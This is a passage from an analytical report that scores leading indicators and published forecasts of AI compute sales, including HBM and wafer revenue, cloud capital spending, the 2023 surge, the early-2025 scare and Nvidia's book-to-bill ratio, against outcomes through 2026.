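With six pairs of quarters, two unrelated series would show a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. Checking several series at several lags makes a chance result more likely. Without the early 2025 dip, the wafer correlation drops to about 0.3, and the HBM correlation to about 0.7 on only five pairs.

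A bigger problem is that each series fell or slowed during the dip for a different reason, and none of these caused the others. HBM sales fell because Chinese buyers had stockpiled before export controls. TSMC's advanced-node revenue probably fell because phone makers buy less after the holidays. Compute slowed because the initial rush for Blackwell chips had passed and the US had blocked sales of the H20.

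A stricter test is to use each series as a forecasting rule and measure how far off it would have been. The table gives the average error for the six quarters from Q3 2024 to Q4 2025.

| Forecast of next quarter's growth in compute sold | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Always 26%, which is 2.5× a year | 9 |
| Same as the HBM market's growth this quarter | 10 |
| Same as wafer revenue's growth this quarter | 12 |
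| Same as compute's own growth this quarter | 12 |

Neither supply series forecast better than a constant growth rate. The 26% figure benefits from hindsight, since Epoch AI published the 2.5-fold estimate only in October 2026. But Epoch AI's older estimate, that the installed total of Nvidia compute grew 2.3-fold a year, gives the same average error. The HBM rule also benefits from hindsight, because Epoch AI published its quarterly HBM series in 2026, after adjusting it to fit the annual totals.

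Most importantly, compute grew about 2.5 times a year throughout these eight quarters, apart from swings between chip generations. A test on this period can therefore show whether an indicator picks up those swings, but not whether it would catch a lasting change in the growth rate. The one clear change on record came just before Epoch AI's component data begin.

The last row of the growth table shows another false warning. TSMC's 5-nanometre revenue fell 7% in the last quarter of 2025, which could have looked like weakening demand for Blackwell, but Nvidia's revenue grew by about a fifth in each of the next two quarters.

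### The surge of 2023

Quarterly compute sales rose nearly sixfold in 2023, while the big cloud companies' total capital spending fell by $5 billion, or 3%, by Vanguard's figures. A forecaster who relied on total capital spending would have missed the growth in compute.

The AI part of the spending rose steeply. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $47.5 billion in the next. If the big cloud companies accounted for half of that revenue in both years, their purchases from Nvidia rose by about $16 billion, from 5% of their capital spending to 15%. Their spending on everything else must then have fallen by about $21 billion, or 14%.

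*AI Expansion*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described generative AI as taking money from other data-centre spending, such as ordinary processors and memory.

The spending formula accounts for the surge almost entirely through the AI share:

$$G_C \approx 0.97 \times 3.3 \times 1.3 \approx 4$$

The compute that Nvidia sold rose roughly fourfold over the calendar year, which is the product of three factors. Total spending shrank slightly (0.97), the share going to Nvidia rose 3.3-fold, and compute per dollar rose about 1.3-fold as the H100 replaced the A100. The 1.3 is calculated from the other figures, so it is not an independent check on them.

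Total capital spending later misled in the opposite direction. Its growth picked up sharply in 2024 and again in 2025, while growth in compute sales was falling from sixfold to about 2.5-fold a year, the one clear turning point on record. Companies could triple AI's share of capital spending from 5% without raising their budgets, but once the share was higher, further growth in compute needed bigger budgets.

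Packaging and memory supply did not predict the surge either, because suppliers expanded in response to it. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC placed rush orders with equipment makers to fill a new packaging plant. CoWoS capacity then grew about 2.6-fold during 2024, the year after the surge in compute began.

Nvidia's guidance was probably the first clear public signal. On 24 May 2023 the company forecast revenue of $11 billion for the quarter to July, when analysts had expected about $7 billion. The quarter was already about four weeks old, so even this signal came after the surge in sales had begun, though well before Nvidia reported the quarter's results.

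### The scare of early 2025

Three pieces of news in early 2025 made a downturn look plausible. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to have needed far less compute than its American rivals, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The same month, analysts reported that Nvidia was cutting its orders for CoWoS packaging. In February the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled data-centre leases totalling a couple of hundred megawatts.

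Growth in compute sales dipped for one quarter and then recovered. The last quarter of the year came in about 2.4 times as high as the last quarter of 2024, almost exactly on trend. Cloud spending didn't weaken either:

- Large cloud operators spent $127 billion in the second quarter, 72% more than a year earlier, by Synergy Research Group's count in Lightwave's *Hyperscaler CapEx jumps to $127B in Q2* (2025). They had more than 1,200 large data centres and planned another 527.
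- In the third quarter they spent $142 billion, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*.
- Worldwide data-centre spending was up 59% on the year in the third quarter, its eighth quarter in a row of double-digit growth, according to Dell'Oro figures in Converge Digest.

The report about packaging orders was partly right. Jensen Huang responded that Nvidia was moving from the older version of CoWoS to the one Blackwell uses, and that its total needs were rising. Stocks of the older type did build up in mid-2025, while the newer type stayed scarce. Anyone who took a cut in orders for one type of packaging to mean that Nvidia would make fewer accelerators would have forecast a fall in output when it was rising.

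The lease cancellations were real but small. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put xAI's Colossus, the largest AI site in March 2025, at 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts. At the same power per chip, 200 megawatts would support about 130,000 H100s, or roughly 5% of the compute sold in that quarter. Microsoft could also install the same chips elsewhere.

DeepSeek's release of R1 was the hardest of the three to interpret, because a cheaper way to train or run a model reduces the compute each task needs but also makes more tasks worth doing. The sales figures suggest that the second effect was at least as large as the first, though they can't show what would have happened without R1.

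The scare was convincing because several hardware indicators seemed to confirm it. The HBM market and advanced wafer revenue both shrank in the first quarter, H100 rents kept falling until at least June, and growth in TSMC's monthly sales slowed from April to October. Total capital spending, which had missed the surge of 2023, was right this time. But this is weak evidence that it can identify false alarms, because it would probably have risen in 2025 even if compute growth had slowed. It had also risen during the real slowdown the year before.

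Nvidia's guidance came out better than either, because it had pointed to both the pause and the recovery.

### Forecasts scored against results

In June 2023, TrendForce's *Major CSPs Aggressively Constructing AI Servers and Boosting Demand for AI Chips* predicted that the HBM on AI accelerators would total 290 million gigabytes in 2023 and grow by 30% or more in 2024. According to Epoch AI's chip counts, Nvidia sold about 1.29 million accelerators in 2023 with up to 80 gigabytes each, or at most 103 million gigabytes. In 2024 it sold 2.67 million H100s and H200s and 0.2 million B200s. Those chips had at least 252 million gigabytes, counting only 80 for each H200 and leaving out the H20 and all of AMD's chips. Growth was therefore at least 140%.

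The forecast of "30% or more" was technically correct, but anyone who planned around 30% would have fallen far short. The forecast also started from too high a level. Epoch AI counts about 2.3 million Nvidia and Google accelerators sold in 2023, which would hold 185 million gigabytes of memory if each had 80 gigabytes.

TrendForce also expected advanced packaging capacity to grow by 30–40% in 2024, provided the equipment was ready. CoWoS capacity grew by about 160%. TrendForce may have meant a broader category than CoWoS, but a gap that large suggests it underestimated how fast TSMC could get tools once customers urgently needed more capacity.

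In 2023, SemiAnalysis forecast that a lack of CoWoS packaging capacity would cause GPU shortages lasting through the second quarter of 2024. This looks about right for the H100. Epoch AI cites a September 2024 Financial Times report, quoting SemiAnalysis, that Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000–23,000 after recent price cuts, compared with an average of about $31,000 in 2023. The forecast was too optimistic about packaging, because the four main chip designers were still using 98–99% of CoWoS supply in the winter of 2024–25, at least two quarters after the shortage was forecast to end. Blackwell had taken up the new capacity.

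In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), Epoch AI judged that chip production, limited mainly by packaging and HBM, would allow companies to devote about 100 million H100-equivalents to training a single model by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. It assumed that accelerator production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. The 2030 figure can't be scored yet, but the growth assumption can be compared with 2025, when CoWoS capacity grew by about 87% from year-end to year-end and the HBM market grew by about 94%. Both are near the top of the assumed range, which is too wide to be much use for spotting an inflection.

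*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, included a forecast that the world's stock of AI compute would grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. The starting point is close to the total in Epoch AI's chip table, 9.6 million at the end of March 2025. At the forecast rate, the stock would have reached about 18 million by the end of 2025 and 28 million by mid-2026. Epoch AI's estimates for those dates are slightly higher, at about 20 million and 32 million.

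The forecast combined annual growth of about 1.65-fold in chip production with 1.35-fold in compute per chip. Both rates were somewhat low, since the main designers' use of packaging wafers grew about 1.8-fold in 2025 and compute per wafer rose about 1.5-fold. These modest errors compound, and if quarterly sales stay on Epoch AI's trend, the stock will be around 140 million by the end of 2027, 40% above the forecast.

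In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading systems had grown 2.5 times a year since 2019 and that their power needs had grown 2.0 times a year. It projected that the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Applying those growth rates to Colossus for 20 months gives about 0.92 million H100-equivalents and 950 megawatts in November 2026. The actual leaders were Colossus 2 in compute, with about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and New Carlisle in power, with 1,037 megawatts. The trend was therefore about a quarter too low for compute and less than a tenth too low for power.

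Epoch AI's 2025 forecast for Colossus 2, which it based on construction plans, was 17% too high. That was slightly more accurate than extending the trend, in the only case where both methods can be scored.

**Cloud spending.** In 2025, a graphic by Voronoi projected that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta would spend $315 billion that year, up 41% from $224 billion in 2024. Vanguard's figures show a 73% increase, and even Bloomberg's lower total of $359 billion would be 60% above Voronoi's 2024 figure.

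The forecasts for 2026 also began too low. Meta's guidance for the year rose from $115–135 billion at first to $130–145 billion by July, according to *Over $700 Billion for 2026*. The four companies' combined plans also rose during the year. Epoch AI came closer to the outcome by extending the past trend.

| Forecast | Basis | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, 2023: HBM on accelerators in 2024 | Buyers' plans and packaging tools | +30% or more | at least +140% |
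| TrendForce, 2023: packaging capacity in 2024 | Tool availability | +30–40% | about +160% (CoWoS) |
| SemiAnalysis, 2023: end of the GPU shortage | Packaging orders and tools | mid-2024 | about right for the H100, too early for packaging |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: compute stock in mid-2026 | Chip output and efficiency | 28 million | about 32 million |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*: largest site in November 2026 | Past growth of large sites | 0.92 million | about 1.2 million |
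| Voronoi: four companies' spending in 2025 | Projections for the year | +41% | +60–73% |
| Epoch AI: five companies' spending in 2026 | Past growth in spending | $770 billion | on course for over $800 billion |

Every growth forecast in the table was too low. Forecasts that extended a past trend missed by less than those that added up companies' current plans, probably because buyers and suppliers kept revising their plans upwards.

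But trend forecasts have been easy to get right since 2024 because growth has been fairly steady. They fail badly when the growth rate changes sharply. Nvidia and Google together sold about 0.53 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2023, 5.9 times as much as a year earlier. Extending that rate would have given a forecast of about 3.1 million for the last quarter of 2024, but the two companies sold 1.5 million. The forecast would have been off by a factor of two after one year, a larger miss than any in the table except TrendForce's on packaging and possibly on HBM. Forecasts based on supply plans were too low that year and the trend was too high, so averaging the two would have come closer than either.

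### Book-to-bill and older indicators

Chip forecasters had leading indicators long before there were AI accelerators. The best known is the book-to-bill ratio, which is the value of new orders in a period divided by the value of the goods billed. SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, published one every month for North American companies until about the end of 2016 and has since published only billings. The ratio is equivalent to:

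$$\text{book-to-bill} = 1 + \frac{\text{change in unfilled orders}}{\text{billings}}$$

When the book-to-bill ratio (new orders divided by sales) is above 1, unfilled orders are growing, and factories will probably be busier in a few months. When it is below 1, factories are filling old orders faster than new ones arrive. In principle, the ratio could give forecasters of AI compute the early warning of a downturn that they lack, because new orders fall before sales do when factories are full.

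Nvidia doesn't publish its unfilled orders, so outsiders can't calculate its ratio. They can roughly estimate the ratio for Nvidia's suppliers from its commitments to them, using its cost of sales in place of their billings. That estimate was a little over 2 in the quarter to October 2025, 7.6 in the quarter to July 2026 and 4.8 in the quarter to October 2026.

The drop from 7.6 to 4.8 mostly reflects the length of the contracts, though under the traditional reading it would mean that growth in orders was fading. A buyer who replaces a one-year agreement with a five-year one at the same monthly volume books five times as much at once and then nothing for years. The ratio used to be easier to interpret because most orders covered a similar, short period. Now that suppliers sell memory on five-year terms, a forecaster would need orders sorted by delivery date, which Nvidia's schedule of commitments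 partly provides.

Book-to-bill also counts inflated orders, like the requests HBM buyers seem to be making, as firm demand, so the ratio tends to peak shortly before customers cancel.
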